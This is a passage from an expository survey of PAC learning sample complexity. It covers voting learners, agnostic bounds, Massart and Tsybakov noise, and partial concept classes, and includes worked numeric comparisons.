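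The expected risk already shows why three votes remove the logarithm. Let p(x) be the probability, over a random block of m examples, that the hypothesis chosen for it is wrong on x. Let G be the set of instances where p(x) exceeds some number a. A hypothesis that fits the examples falling in G usually has a small error rate within G, yet the average error rate there is above a. This is possible only if few examples fall in G. The probability of G is in fact at most a constant times

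d ln(e/a)/(am).

The expected risk of one hypothesis is the integral of this probability over a from 0 to 1. The factor 1/a gives more weight to small values of a, which produces the logarithm. The vote is wrong only if two independent hypotheses are wrong together, which has probability p(x)² for each pair. The average of p(x)² is the integral of the same probability multiplied by 2a. The factor a cancels the 1/a, and the integral of ln(e/a) from 0 to 1 is 2, so the expected risk is of order d/m. For the high-probability bound, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy use a similar argument with several test instances at once.

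The guarantees differ enormously in their constants. The last column gives the number of examples that each one requires for d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

| Learner | Risk is at most | Examples required |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | (2/n)(d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)) | About 29,000 |
| Vote over Hanneke's training sets | 1,800(d + ln(18/δ))/(n + 1) | About 2.9 million |
| Bagging | Constant × (d + ln(1/δ))/n | Constant not specified |
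| Vote over one-inclusion rules | 9.64(d + ln(2/δ))/n | About 13,200 |
| Vote of three | 10⁷(d + ln(1/δ))/n | About 13 billion |

These figures depend more on the proofs than on the learners, which may need far fewer examples. But they show that the logarithm matters little at ordinary sample sizes. With the constant 1,800, Hanneke's bound drops below the ERM bound only when n/d exceeds roughly 10²⁷⁰.

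The theorems about voting assume that a rule in the class generated the labels, but they also hold whenever L* = 0. In that case, for any η > 0, the class contains a hypothesis whose risk is at most η. Replacing the true labels with that hypothesis's labels adds at most nη to the failure probability, where n is the number of examples, and at most η to the risk. Both additions can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a small enough η.

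### Why one error is decisive

All of these upper bounds rely on a single error being enough to rule out a hypothesis. A hypothesis with risk 0.01 makes its first error after 100 examples on average, and the probability that it makes no error on 300 examples is about 0.05. ε appears in the sample complexity as 1/ε because the learner only has to check whether a hypothesis ever errs, not measure how often.

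Without realizability, both the better and the worse hypothesis make errors, so the learner has to compare their error rates. Suppose the class contains only the constants 0 and 1, and each label is 1 with probability 0.505. Their risks are 0.505 and 0.495, which also differ by 0.01. But after 300 examples, the worse hypothesis has made fewer errors than the better one about 41% of the time.

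## How many examples does the agnostic setting need, and what lies between?

If the constant 0 has risk 0.505 and the constant 1 has risk 0.495, it takes about 27,000 examples for the better one to have made fewer errors with probability 0.95. In the realizable setting, 299 examples were enough to learn integer thresholds with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The worst-case number of examples grows like 1/ε² in the agnostic setting and like 1/ε in the realizable one. Between these extremes, the number depends on L* and on how the noise is spread over the instances.

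### Estimating all the risks at once

For a finite class, the agnostic bound follows from *Hoeffding's inequality*, which Diochnos uses throughout the survey of label noise. If n independent values lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from its expected value by ξ or more is at most 2e^(−2nξ²).

1. Fix a hypothesis h. Its errors on the sample are n independent values, each 0 or 1, with average êr(h) and mean er(h). Taking ξ = ε/2, the two differ by ε/2 or more with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2).
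2. By the union bound, this happens for at least one hypothesis with probability at most 2|H|e^(−nε²/2).
3. That is at most δ whenever

n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε².

If every hypothesis's empirical risk is within ε/2 of its true risk, ERM has excess risk at most ε. Hanneke and Moran use the same calculation for finite classes.

For 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 20,000 × ln(40,000), so 211,933 examples are enough, compared with 991 in the realizable setting. The size of the class still matters little, since having a million hypotheses raises the bound only to 350,088. Accuracy matters much more than in the realizable setting, because halving ε now quadruples the bound.

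### Why the square is unavoidable

No learner can avoid the factor 1/ε² in general. Take two hypotheses that disagree on an instance x, and suppose every example contains x. The label agrees with one hypothesis with probability 1/2 + γ and with the other with probability 1/2 − γ, but the learner does not know which hypothesis is favored. Choosing the wrong label for x gives an excess risk of 2γ. If ε is below 2γ, the learner has to distinguish a coin with bias 1/2 + γ from one with bias 1/2 − γ.

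Hanneke and Moran take the number of tosses this requires from a 1999 textbook by Anthony and Bartlett. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of the two biased coins the learner sees. If γ < 1/5, δ ≤ 1/(8e) ≈ 0.046 and

n < (1/(8γ²)) · ln(1/(8δ)),

then every method of guessing, including randomized ones, is wrong with probability greater than δ. Setting γ just above ε/2 shows that a learner needs at least about ln(1/(8δ))/(2ε²) examples. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, that is about 12,600. Hoeffding's inequality shows that ERM succeeds with about 92,000, so the two bounds differ by a constant factor of about seven.

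The square comes from the size of random fluctuations. In n tosses of the coin with bias 1/2 + γ, heads outnumber tails by 2γn on average, but the difference typically varies by about √n. The bias can be detected only when 2γn is larger than √n, so n must be larger than 1/(4γ²), which is 1/ε² when γ = ε/2.

This argument applies to every class with at least two hypotheses. A class with two opposite rules, such as the constants 0 and 1, is an extreme case, because a single example shows which rule is right in the realizable setting.

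The dependence on d comes from using d coins. Suppose the class shatters d instances, x is drawn uniformly from them, and each instance has its own coin, with γ a fixed multiple of ε. The excess risk is 2γ times the fraction of coins the learner misjudges, so the learner must judge most of them correctly. That takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses of each coin, or d/ε² examples in total. Together, the two arguments give a lower bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

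### ERM reaches the best order

Zou credits Talagrand (1994) with showing that ERM attains this order for every class with finite VC dimension. Massart and Nédélec (2006) write in *Risk bounds for statistical learning* that the early bounds had an extra logarithm because they counted labellings directly. A technique called *chaining* removes the logarithm.

A union bound over all the labellings counts each one as a separate risk of failure, even when two labellings are nearly the same. Chaining instead uses a series of finite lists of hypotheses, chosen so that every hypothesis in the class is within distance 2⁻ʲ of some member of the j-th list. The distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they disagree. For a class of VC dimension d, the j-th list needs at most (C·2ʲ)ᵈ members, for some constant C. The error of any hypothesis is then the error of a crude approximation plus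 a series of corrections, one for each list.

The correction at level j compares two hypotheses that disagree on a fraction of instances of order 2⁻ʲ. Its fluctuation is of order √(2⁻ʲ/n), and the union bound over the list multiplies this by about √(dj). Adding up the levels gives

√(d/n) · (√(1/2) + √(2/4) + √(3/8) + …).

The sum in brackets is finite, so the total is of order √(d/n), with no logarithm.

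In the agnostic setting, ERM needs at most a constant factor more examples than the best learner, but in the realizable setting it can need more by a logarithmic factor. *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* (Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas, 2025) explains this difference by the fact that distributions with small L* are easier to learn. The agnostic guarantee has to cover the hardest distributions, so a learner can use more examples than necessary on easier ones and still count as optimal.

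### How the number of examples depends on L*

To see how L* enters, compare a hypothesis h with the best hypothesis h* in a finite class. Score an example 1 if only h is wrong, −1 if only h* is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The average score over many examples approaches the excess risk of h, which we can call Δ. The score is non-zero only where the two hypotheses disagree, so its variance is at most

r = P[h(x) ≠ h*(x)].

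After n examples, the total score is nΔ on average and varies by at most about √(nr). The excess risk can be detected above this variation when n is larger than about r/Δ².

With the nearly fair coin, the two hypotheses disagree on every example, so r = 1 and the number is 1/Δ². In the realizable setting h* is never wrong, so r = Δ and the number is only 1/Δ. In general, exactly one of the two hypotheses is wrong wherever they disagree. Therefore

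r ≤ er(h) + er(h*) = 2L* + Δ,

and the number of examples is of order L*/ε² + 1/ε for a given class and δ.

*Bernstein's inequality*, which takes the variance into account, turns this estimate into a guarantee. It shows that ERM over a finite class meets the agnostic goal whenever

n ≥ (4L*/ε² + 10/(3ε)) · ln(|H|/δ).

For a class of VC dimension d, Mathiasen and colleagues proved the corresponding result in August 2026. With probability at least 1 − δ, their learner satisfies

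er(ĥ) ≤ L* + C·(√(L*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the class or the distribution. Making each of the two terms at most ε/2 gives a sample size of order

(d + log(1/δ)) · (L*/ε² + 1/ε).

The table shows the second factor for ε = 0.01, along with the number of examples that the Bernstein bound requires for 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05.

| L* | L*/ε² + 1/ε | Examples for 1,000 hypotheses |
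|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | About 3,300 |
| 0.01 | 200 | About 7,300 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | About 42,900 |
| 0.25 | 2,600 | About 102,300 |

The two terms are equal when L* = ε. If L* is well below ε, the learner needs about as many examples as in the realizable setting. If L* is well above ε, the term with ε² is much larger than the other. With L* = 0.1, for example, halving ε from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the factor from 1,100 to 4,200, whereas with L* = 0 the factor only doubles.

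A learner that is allowed up to twice the best possible risk, L*, can set ε = L*. The factor in the bound is then 2/L*, so the learner needs about as many examples as it would to learn from realizable data with accuracy L*.

No learner can improve on this dependence on L* by more than a constant factor. Mathiasen and colleagues derive the matching lower bound from constructions in a 1996 book by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. The idea is to give the instance with the coin a small probability q and let the best hypothesis make no errors elsewhere. If γ is small, L* is about q/2, and misjudging the coin gives an excess risk of 2γq. Setting this equal to ε gives γ = ε/(2q). The sample contains only about nq tosses, and the learner needs on the order of 1/γ² = 4q²/ε² of them. So n must be of order q/ε², which is the same order as L*/ε².

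*Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to more than two labels, for every fixed L*. The proof assistant Lean has checked its main theorems. Bounds that improve when L* is small are often called "optimistic". The multiclass bound needs two dimensions instead of one. The Natarajan dimension determines the slow 1/√n term, and the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension determines the 1/n term.

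### What ERM loses when L* is small

Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) showed in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* that ERM's excess risk can exceed the optimal bound by a factor of √ln(1/L*), and that every proper learner has the same gap on some classes.

The hard class has about d/L* instances, and each hypothesis outputs 0 on exactly d of them. Every label is 1, so the risk of a hypothesis is the total probability of its d instances. A proper learner therefore has to find the d least probable instances. Some instances are rare in the sample only by chance, and the more instances there are, the more misleading the lowest counts become. An improper learner can just output the constant 1. This class is the agnostic counterpart of the realizable example in which a proper learner had to find the one integer that never occurred.

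The improper learner of Hanneke and colleagues looks for pairs of nearly optimal hypotheses that often disagree. Wherever h₁ and h₂ disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so

P[both are wrong] = (er(h₁) + er(h₂) − P[h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)])/2.

If two hypotheses both have risk close to L* and often disagree, they must make fewer errors where they agree. The learner sets aside the region where they disagree and searches for another such pair on the rest. The search ends when all the nearly optimal hypotheses are close together, so that ERM can compare them accurately, or when the remaining errors are so rare that the logarithm has no significant effect. The learner then runs ERM separately on the part it set aside, which has probability of order L*.

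The next table compares the bounds on excess risk, leaving out constant factors and writing D for d + ln(1/δ).

| Learner | Excess risk is at most of order |
|---|---|
| ERM | √(L*(d ln(1/L*) + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n |
| Hanneke and colleagues | √(L*D/n) + ln⁵(n/d)·D/n |
| Asilis and colleagues | L* + √(L*D/n) + D/n |
| Mathiasen and colleagues | √(L*D/n) + D/n |

The factor ln⁵(n/d) is about 15,700 when n is a thousand times d, so the 2024 learner improves on ERM's guarantee only for very large samples. Asilis and colleagues removed the logarithms by allowing a risk of up to 2.1L* plus the optimal terms. When L* is at most of order D/n, the extra 1.1L* is at most a constant multiple of the last term. But when L* is 0.1, their guarantee allows a risk of 0.21 no matter how large the sample is. Their learner combines ERM outputs and is computationally efficient, given a way to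 run ERM.

### An optimal learner

Mathiasen and colleagues reach the optimal bound by extending the one-inclusion graph to data that no hypothesis fits. In the agnostic setting any labelling of the n instances may be the true one, so the vertices are all 2ⁿ labellings, including those that the class doesn't produce, and the graph is an n-dimensional cube. Philip Long introduced this construction in the 1990s.

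**Orienting the cube.** As before, the directions of the edges determine the predictions, and the out-degree of a labelling v is the number of wrong predictions when we hide its labels one at a time. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) describes the learner's task as spreading the errors as evenly as possible over the possible truths. In the agnostic setting, labellings far from the class can have more errors, so the aim is instead to keep each out-degree only slightly above ρ(v), the smallest number of errors that any hypothesis in the class makes on v.

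To find suitable directions, Mathiasen and colleagues imagine hiding a random half of the labels, fitting the best hypothesis to the visible half, and testing it on a hidden instance. Two labellings that differ only on that instance give the same fitted hypothesis, which is wrong for exactly one of them. The two labellings' probabilities of error on that instance therefore add up to 1, and they serve as a fractional direction for the edge between them. Hall's theorem then turns these fractions into ordinary directions.

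The expected errors of v in this thought experiment add up to at most ρ(v) plus an allowance for overfitting. A simple bound on the allowance is of order √(dn), which is too large when ρ(v) is small. But to apply Hall's theorem to a set of labellings, one only has to count the edges inside that set. The key lemma bounds the allowance separately for every subset of instances, and this brings the out-degree down to

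ρ(v) + 120√(dρ(v)) + 7,202d.

Dividing by n gives a bound on the leave-one-out error, which is the fraction of hidden labels that the learner gets wrong. This fraction is at most L̂ + 120√(dL̂/n) + 7,202d/n, where L̂ is the smallest empirical risk in the class. As in the realizable setting, this also gives a bound on the expected risk.

**Averaging over prefixes.** To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, the learner again trains the rule on many prefixes of its data, here from about the first n/3 examples to the first 2n/3. It then averages the predictions instead of taking a majority vote. This gives each instance a score, which we can read as the probability of predicting 1.

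**Choosing a threshold.** A majority vote could double the risk, which is harmless when L* = 0 but here would replace L* by 2L*. The learner instead uses the last third of the sample to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as 1. Predicting at random according to the scores is the same as picking a cut-off at random, so some cut-off must do at least as well as random prediction. The cut-offs form a simple class of thresholds, so choosing among them by ERM adds little error.

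The learner does not need to know L* or δ. The proof gives the constant 2·10⁸ when the bound contains log(48/δ), or 7·10⁸ when it contains log(1/δ) and δ is at most 1/2. With the smaller constant, d = 10, L* = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires about 7·10²⁰ examples. The theorem establishes how the number of examples grows, but gives no useful sample size. It is also not a practical reason to give up ERM, since the factor of ln(1/L*) that ERM can add to the main term of the sample size is only 2.3 when L* = 0.1 and 4.6 when L* = 0.01.

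### Noise that barely slows learning

The lower bound for a given L* uses labels that are almost fair coin tosses. Massart and Nédélec asked what happens when such labels cannot occur. Suppose the true rule belongs to the class and noise flips every label with probability 1/4. Then L* = 1/4, and the table above gives a factor of 2,600 for ε = 0.01. But a hypothesis that disagrees with the true rule on a fraction r of instances has excess risk r/2. An excess risk of 0.01 therefore means the two disagree on only 2% of instances, and r/ε² is 200.

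*Massart noise* is a more general condition of this kind. Writing p(x) for the probability of label 1 given x, it requires

|p(x) − 1/2| ≥ γ for every x,

and it also requires the class to contain the Bayes rule, which outputs the more likely label. The distribution is then Bayes-realizable. The amount of noise may vary between instances, but no label can be close to a fair coin toss. Each disagreement with the Bayes rule at x costs |2p(x) − 1|, which is at least 2γ, so

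Δ ≥ 2γr, or r ≤ Δ/(2γ).

The number of examples, r/Δ², is therefore of order 1/(γε). For a finite class, Bernstein's inequality gives the guarantee

n ≥ (1/γ + 4/3) · ln(|H|/δ)/ε.

With 1,000 hypotheses, γ = 1/4, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ERM needs 5,282 examples, while the bound that uses only L* gives about 102,300. The learner does not have to know γ or do anything differently.

For a class of VC dimension d, Massart and Nédélec proved that ERM has expected excess risk of order (d/(γn))·(1 + log(nγ²/d)) when γ is larger than about √(d/n). For smaller γ, the condition does not help, and the rate remains √(d/n). Their lower bound for all learners is the smaller of √(d/n) and d/(γn), up to a constant. Whether the logarithm is necessary depends on the class. For halfspaces in two or more dimensions, it is necessary for every learner as long as γ stays below its noiseless value of 1/2.

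Requiring an efficient algorithm can remove part of this advantage. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) studies halfspaces when every instance lies at least a fixed distance from the boundary. Without limits on computation, about 1/ε examples are enough. There is evidence that efficient algorithms need about 1/ε², and the paper's algorithm needs nearly that few. In addition, efficient algorithms achieve an error of η + ε, where η is the highest noise rate allowed, and this may be larger than L* + ε when most instances have less noise.

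### When some labels are close to coin tosses

Massart noise excludes many ordinary situations. Suppose x is uniform on [0, 1] and p(x) = x, so that label 1 gradually becomes more likely. The Bayes rule outputs 1 when x ≥ 1/2, but near 1/2 the labels are almost fair coin tosses. *Tsybakov noise*, which goes back to work by Mammen and Tsybakov in 1999, allows such instances as long as they are rare. It requires the class to contain the Bayes rule and

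P[|p(x) − 1/2| ≤ t] ≤ a·t^(α/(1−α)) for every t > 0,

for some constants a > 0 and 0 < α < 1. A larger α means fewer nearly random labels.

The condition again limits how far apart good hypotheses can be. Suppose h disagrees with the Bayes rule on a fraction r of instances, and choose t so that at most r/2 of all instances have |p(x) − 1/2| ≤ t. On the remaining disagreements, which have probability at least r/2, each costs more than 2t. So the excess risk is at least tr. Since t can be of order r^((1−α)/α), the excess risk is at least of order r^(1/α). Hence r is at most of order ε^α for a hypothesis with excess risk ε, and r/ε² is of order

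1/ε^(2−α).

The number of examples needed goes from the agnostic 1/ε² to the realizable 1/ε as α goes from 0 to 1. In the example with p(x) = x, the probability that |x − 1/2| ≤ t is at most 2t, so α = 1/2. A threshold at c has excess risk (c − 1/2)², so a threshold with excess risk 0.01 disagrees with the best threshold, 1/2, with probability 0.1.

The next table compares this example with three other distributions. In the last distribution, two hypotheses disagree on half of the instances. On those instances, the label agrees with the better hypothesis with probability 0.51, and the other instances have no noise.

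| Noise | L* | r when excess risk is 0.01 | r/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Every label flipped with probability 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 200 |
| p(x) = x | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Nearly fair labels on half of the instances | 0.245 | 0.5 | 5,000 |

The last three distributions have almost the same L*, but the number of examples differs by a factor of up to 25.

For general classes, the best upper bound under Tsybakov noise exceeded the lower bound by a logarithmic factor for twenty years. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) removed this factor, showing that the optimal sample complexity is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε^(2−α). Its algorithm separates the instances by noise level. If two nearly optimal hypotheses disagree on a large region, many labels there must be close to random, since otherwise one would be clearly worse. The algorithm collects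 such regions, repeats the search inside them at a higher noise level, and stops after about log log(n/d) rounds. It then returns a hypothesis from the class that is close to the best in every region.

The learner is proper, which was unexpected because proper learners cannot be optimal for every class in the realizable setting. The logarithm disappears under Tsybakov noise but is necessary for halfspaces under Massart noise, even though Massart noise is the stronger condition. The two results are compatible because the constant in the new bound depends on α. The proof contains a factor of 1/(1 − α), which grows without limit as Tsybakov noise approaches Massart noise.

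### When the best rule is outside the class

Massart and Tsybakov noise both require the class to contain the Bayes rule. Without this requirement, learning can be slow even when the labels have no noise. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* studies this case of deterministic labels, which follow a fixed rule that may lie outside the class.

The number of examples needed here depends on the *diameter* K of the class, the largest number of instances on which two hypotheses can disagree. Ben-David and Urner showed in 2014 that if K is infinite, the number is still at least of order log(1/δ)/ε². Their result applies to the integer thresholds, since h₀ and h_z disagree on z integers and z can be arbitrarily large. The bound holds because a sample from a huge set of instances rarely contains the same instance twice, so labels fixed in advance by slightly biased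 coin tosses look just like noise.

If K is finite, a learner can memorize the labels it has seen and use ERM for the other instances. For a fixed VC dimension and δ, about K^(1/3)/ε examples are then enough, up to logarithmic factors, and some classes need that many. The earlier upper bound was about K/ε.

A rough calculation explains the cube root. Suppose K instances share a total probability q, and their labels come from coins of bias 1/2 ± γ. A learner that guesses the direction of the bias wrongly loses about 2γq compared with the better hypothesis. Finding the direction takes about 1/γ² examples from this region. By then the learner has memorized about 1/γ² of the K labels, and because the better hypothesis is wrong on nearly half of them, memorizing gains about q/(2γ²K). This gain offsets the loss unless γ is at least of order K^(−1/3). At that value, with ε of order γq, the learner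 needs about 1/(γ²q) examples in total, which is of order K^(1/3)/ε.

Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, combined label noise with a Bayes rule that may lie outside the class. If the noise satisfies |p(x) − 1/2| ≥ γ, an improper learner needs about K/(γε) examples in this setting, up to logarithmic factors. ERM can need many more, because it must choose one hypothesis even when several with nearly the same risk are far apart.

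They also found that a small change to the rules of the problem removes the slow rate for every class with finite VC dimension, whatever the noise. The learner may *abstain* on an instance, at a cost of 1/2 − s for some small s > 0, just below the cost of a random guess. Suppose two nearly optimal hypotheses disagree on a region of probability r. On average they are wrong on half of it, at a cost of r/2, while abstaining there costs (1/2 − s)r. The saving of sr offsets the uncertainty about which hypothesis is better, which is of order √(r/n). Whatever r is,

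√(r/n) − sr ≤ 1/(4sn),

so for a fixed s the net loss shrinks like 1/n. For a class of VC dimension d, their learner has excess cost of order (d/n)·log(n/d), almost the realizable rate.

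## What changes when hypotheses are partly undefined or errors are unbounded?

So far, every hypothesis has labelled every instance, and every error has counted equally. If either assumption fails, a class can contain a perfect fit for every sample while all its hypotheses have large risk, even in cases where the earlier results rule this out when both assumptions hold.

### Hypotheses with gaps

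In a *partial concept class*, each hypothesis labels an instance 0, 1 or ⋆, where ⋆ means "undefined" and always counts as an error. *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) introduced these classes to express assumptions about the data, such as a gap between the instances labelled 0 and those labelled 1. The VC dimension is defined as usual, except that only labellings with no ⋆ count towards shattering a set.

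The main example is halfspaces with a *margin*, which are undefined close to their boundary. Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces*, take the instances to be vectors of length 1. In terms of labels 0 and 1, the hypothesis for a vector w of length 1 is

h_w(x) = 1 if w·x ≥ γ, 0 if w·x ≤ −γ, and ⋆ otherwise.

Without the margin, the VC dimension of these halfspaces equals the number of coordinates. With it, the VC dimension is at most 1/γ², however many coordinates there are. The proof uses the *Perceptron*, a learner from the 1950s that keeps a vector v, starting at 0, and predicts 1 when v·x > 0 and 0 otherwise. After a mistake it adds x to v if the label was 1 and subtracts x if the label was 0. Each mistake raises v·w by at least γ but raises the squared length of v by at most 1. After M mistakes,

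γM ≤ v·w ≤ |v| ≤ √M,

so M ≤ 1/γ². If the class shatters k instances, an adversary can present them one by one and always reveal the label that the Perceptron did not predict. This forces k mistakes, so k ≤ 1/γ². With γ = 0.1 the VC dimension is at most 100, and 100 perpendicular vectors attain it.

### Realizability without a good hypothesis

A sample is realizable by a partial class if some hypothesis in the class is defined on every instance in the sample and agrees with every label. Alon and colleagues call a distribution realizable if, for every n, a sample of n independent examples drawn from it is realizable with probability 1. This condition is the weakest of those compared earlier.

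Alon and colleagues show that L* = 0 still implies this condition for partial classes. The earlier union-bound argument also works here, with ⋆ counted as an error.

The converse holds if the examples come from a countable set. Any finite set of possible examples has a positive probability of appearing together in some sample, so one hypothesis fits them all. Some finite set covers almost all the probability, so a hypothesis that fits it has risk close to 0.

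The converse can fail on an uncountable set, even for a simple partial class. For each finite subset A of [0, 1], let h_A output 1 on A and ⋆ elsewhere. Let x be uniform on [0, 1] and let every label be 1.

Every sample is realizable but every hypothesis has risk 1, as with the earlier class of finite subsets, whose rules output 0 outside A. The earlier class's failure was unsurprising because it had infinite VC dimension, but this class has VC dimension 0, since no hypothesis outputs 0. The constant rule 1 has risk 0 but is not in the class. For partial classes, finite VC dimension no longer guarantees that realizable samples come from a distribution with L* = 0.

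Under the infimum definition this distribution would not be realizable, so a learner for realizable data would not have to succeed on it. That would be odd, since every label is 1 and each sample is consistent with some hypothesis in the class. Under the sample definition, the learner must succeed on this distribution.

### Why ERM fails

In this example, uniform convergence fails as badly as possible, because for every sample some hypothesis has empirical risk 0 and risk 1. Every proper learner, including ERM over the class, always has risk 1.

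Proper learners can fail even when the class contains a perfect hypothesis. Take N instances, with N even, and let each hypothesis output 0 on exactly half of them and ⋆ on the rest. Pick the target at random and draw x uniformly from the N/2 instances on which it is defined. A proper learner that has seen N/4 different instances must guess which N/4 of the other 3N/4 the target is also defined on. On average it misses two thirds of them, or N/6 of the target's N/2 instances, so its expected risk is 1/3. Combining versions of this class for larger and larger N gives a class that no proper learner can learn from any fixed number of examples, although its VC dimension is 0 and an improper learner that always predicts 0 makes no errors.

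One remedy is to run ERM over an ordinary class instead, such as the class containing only the constant 0. That class must be a *disambiguation*, meaning that it can fit every sample the partial class can fit. Alon and colleagues found a partial class with VC dimension 1 whose disambiguations all have infinite VC dimension.

The construction puts each edge of a graph into exactly one of n groups. The edges in group i join every vertex in a set Lᵢ to every vertex in a disjoint set Rᵢ. The instances are the numbers 1 to n, and each vertex v gives one hypothesis, which outputs 0 on i if v is in Lᵢ, 1 if v is in Rᵢ, and ⋆ otherwise.

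No two instances i and j are shattered. If one vertex had labels 0 and 0 on them and another had 1 and 1, the edge between those vertices would belong to both groups. The hypotheses of neighbouring vertices have opposite labels on the group containing their edge, so any disambiguation must extend them differently. Using these extensions as colours therefore gives a valid colouring of the graph, and the disambiguation has at least as many rules as the minimum number of colours. Work on communication complexity had produced graphs of this kind for which that minimum grows faster than any fixed power of n. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, classes of bounded VC dimension cannot have that many labellings for every n. Putting the classes for all n side by side gives the partial class with no disambiguation of finite VC dimension.

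Once the constant 0 is added to the partial class, this rules out learning it by ERM over any ordinary class. An ordinary class that is not a disambiguation fails to fit some realizable sample, so all its rules have risk bounded away from zero under the uniform distribution on that sample. If the class is a disambiguation, it shatters arbitrarily large sets, so when every label is 0, ERM may return a rule that outputs 1 on every instance not in the sample.

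Disambiguations on a finite set of instances need not be much larger than in this example, since a partial class of VC dimension d on n instances always has one with at most n^(O(d log n)) rules. An algorithm can extend each hypothesis by going through the instances in order and guessing whichever label leaves a subclass that shatters more sets. It uses the guess unless the hypothesis is defined there and disagrees. In that case, it uses the hypothesis's label and keeps only the hypotheses that share it. Each correction at least halves the number of shattered sets, which starts at roughly nᵈ or less, so there are at most 1 + d log₂ n corrections. The positions of the corrections determine the extension, so counting the possible positions gives the bound on the number of rules.

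The 2021 paper left open whether halfspaces with margin γ have a disambiguation whose VC dimension depends only on γ. Blondal and colleagues answered the corresponding question for the *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an adversary can force in online prediction. The partial class has Littlestone dimension at most 1/γ², but the Littlestone dimension of every disambiguation grows without limit as the number of coordinates increases. Their result does not settle the question for the VC dimension.

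### How many examples partial classes need

Alon and colleagues proved that a partial class is learnable in either setting exactly when its VC dimension is finite. In the realizable setting, the one-inclusion graph still works because it uses only labellings of n + 1 instances. The learner keeps the labellings that contain no ⋆ and treats them as an ordinary class. Its expected risk is at most d/(n + 1), as before.

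To get a guarantee with high probability, Alon and colleagues combined several such predictors and obtained an upper bound of order (d log²(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. They asked whether the log²(d/ε) factor was necessary. Aden-Ali and colleagues showed in 2023 that it is not, because a vote over one-inclusion rules can be analyzed without uniform convergence. The optimal order is (d + log(1/δ))/ε, the same as for ordinary classes.

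The other voting methods do not carry over as easily, because they combine hypotheses that ERM returns. In the example on [0, 1], a vote of three such hypotheses is undefined almost everywhere. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (Kalavasis, Velegkas and Karbasi, 2022) extended the theory of partial classes to any finite number of labels.

### Two agnostic goals

For partial classes there are two ways to define the best possible risk in the agnostic setting. One is L*, the infimum of the risk, with ⋆ counting as an error. The other is the limit of the smallest empirical risk:

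L_S = lim E[min êr(h) over all h in H] as n → ∞.

The limit L_S exists because the expected smallest empirical risk on n examples never falls as n grows. It never falls because the smallest empirical risk on n examples is at least the average of the smallest empirical risks on the n subsets that each leave out one example. L_S is never larger than L*, because every hypothesis has a risk at least as large as the expected smallest empirical risk. For ordinary classes with finite VC dimension, L_S equals L*.

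In the example on [0, 1], L* = 1 and L_S = 0. A learner that always outputs 0 is wrong on every example, yet meets the goal based on L*. So a learner can be agnostic in the L* sense and still fail on realizable data. Alon and colleagues therefore chose L_S, which is 0 exactly when the distribution is realizable in their sense. Any learner that meets the goal based on L_S also meets the one based on L*.

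Their agnostic learner finds the largest realizable part of the sample and fits it perfectly with a vote of predictors, each trained on a few examples from that part. A small number of examples determines the whole vote, so the vote's empirical risk is close to its risk. The learner needs on the order of (d log²(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, while the lower bound is (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

Zou closed this gap in November 2026 with a learner that matches the order of the lower bound under both definitions. ChatGPT-6 Astra produced the first draft of the paper.

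The proof first considers labels that are fair coin tosses. A rule fixed in advance gets half of them wrong on average, but a hypothesis chosen after seeing them can do better. Zou shows that the best hypothesis for each outcome still makes at least n/2 − C√(dn) errors on average, for some constant C.

As in the ordinary case, the proof uses chaining, which requires short lists of labellings that approximate the class. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues had just provided such lists for partial classes in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026). For each hypothesis, the list contains a labelling that it contradicts on at most a fraction ε of the instances. But two labellings that are both close to one hypothesis can differ everywhere it is undefined, which makes the corrections between lists too large. Zou replaces the labellings with averages, which can take values between the two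 labels, and stops refining the value at an instance once at least three quarters of the relevant hypotheses are undefined on it.

For ordinary classes, the coin-toss bound would imply uniform convergence. Here it does not, because flipping a label turns an ordinary error into a correct prediction, but ⋆ is an error under either label. For example, uniform convergence fails for the class on [0, 1], even though the class makes n/2 errors on coin tosses because it can fit only the 1s.

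Zou's learner avoids uniform convergence by adding noise to its own training data. To predict the label of x, it does the following:

1. Choose a noise rate β uniformly between 0 and 1/2, and flip each training label with probability β.
2. Find the fewest errors that any hypothesis makes on the noisy sample with (x, 0) added, and the fewest with (x, 1) added.
3. Favour the label with fewer errors, or split the prediction equally if they tie.

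The learner averages over all choices of β and all flips, which gives a probability of predicting 1. To see why this works, hide each of the n labels in a sample in turn. Let Φ(β) be the expected minimum number of errors on the full sample after flipping every label with probability β. Its derivative Φ′(β) adds up, over all the examples, how many more errors the class must make when that example's label is wrong instead of right. These differences also determine the predictions, so the expected number of mistakes on hidden labels at noise rate β is (n − Φ′(β))/2. Averaging over β gives

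n/2 − Φ(1/2) + Φ(0).

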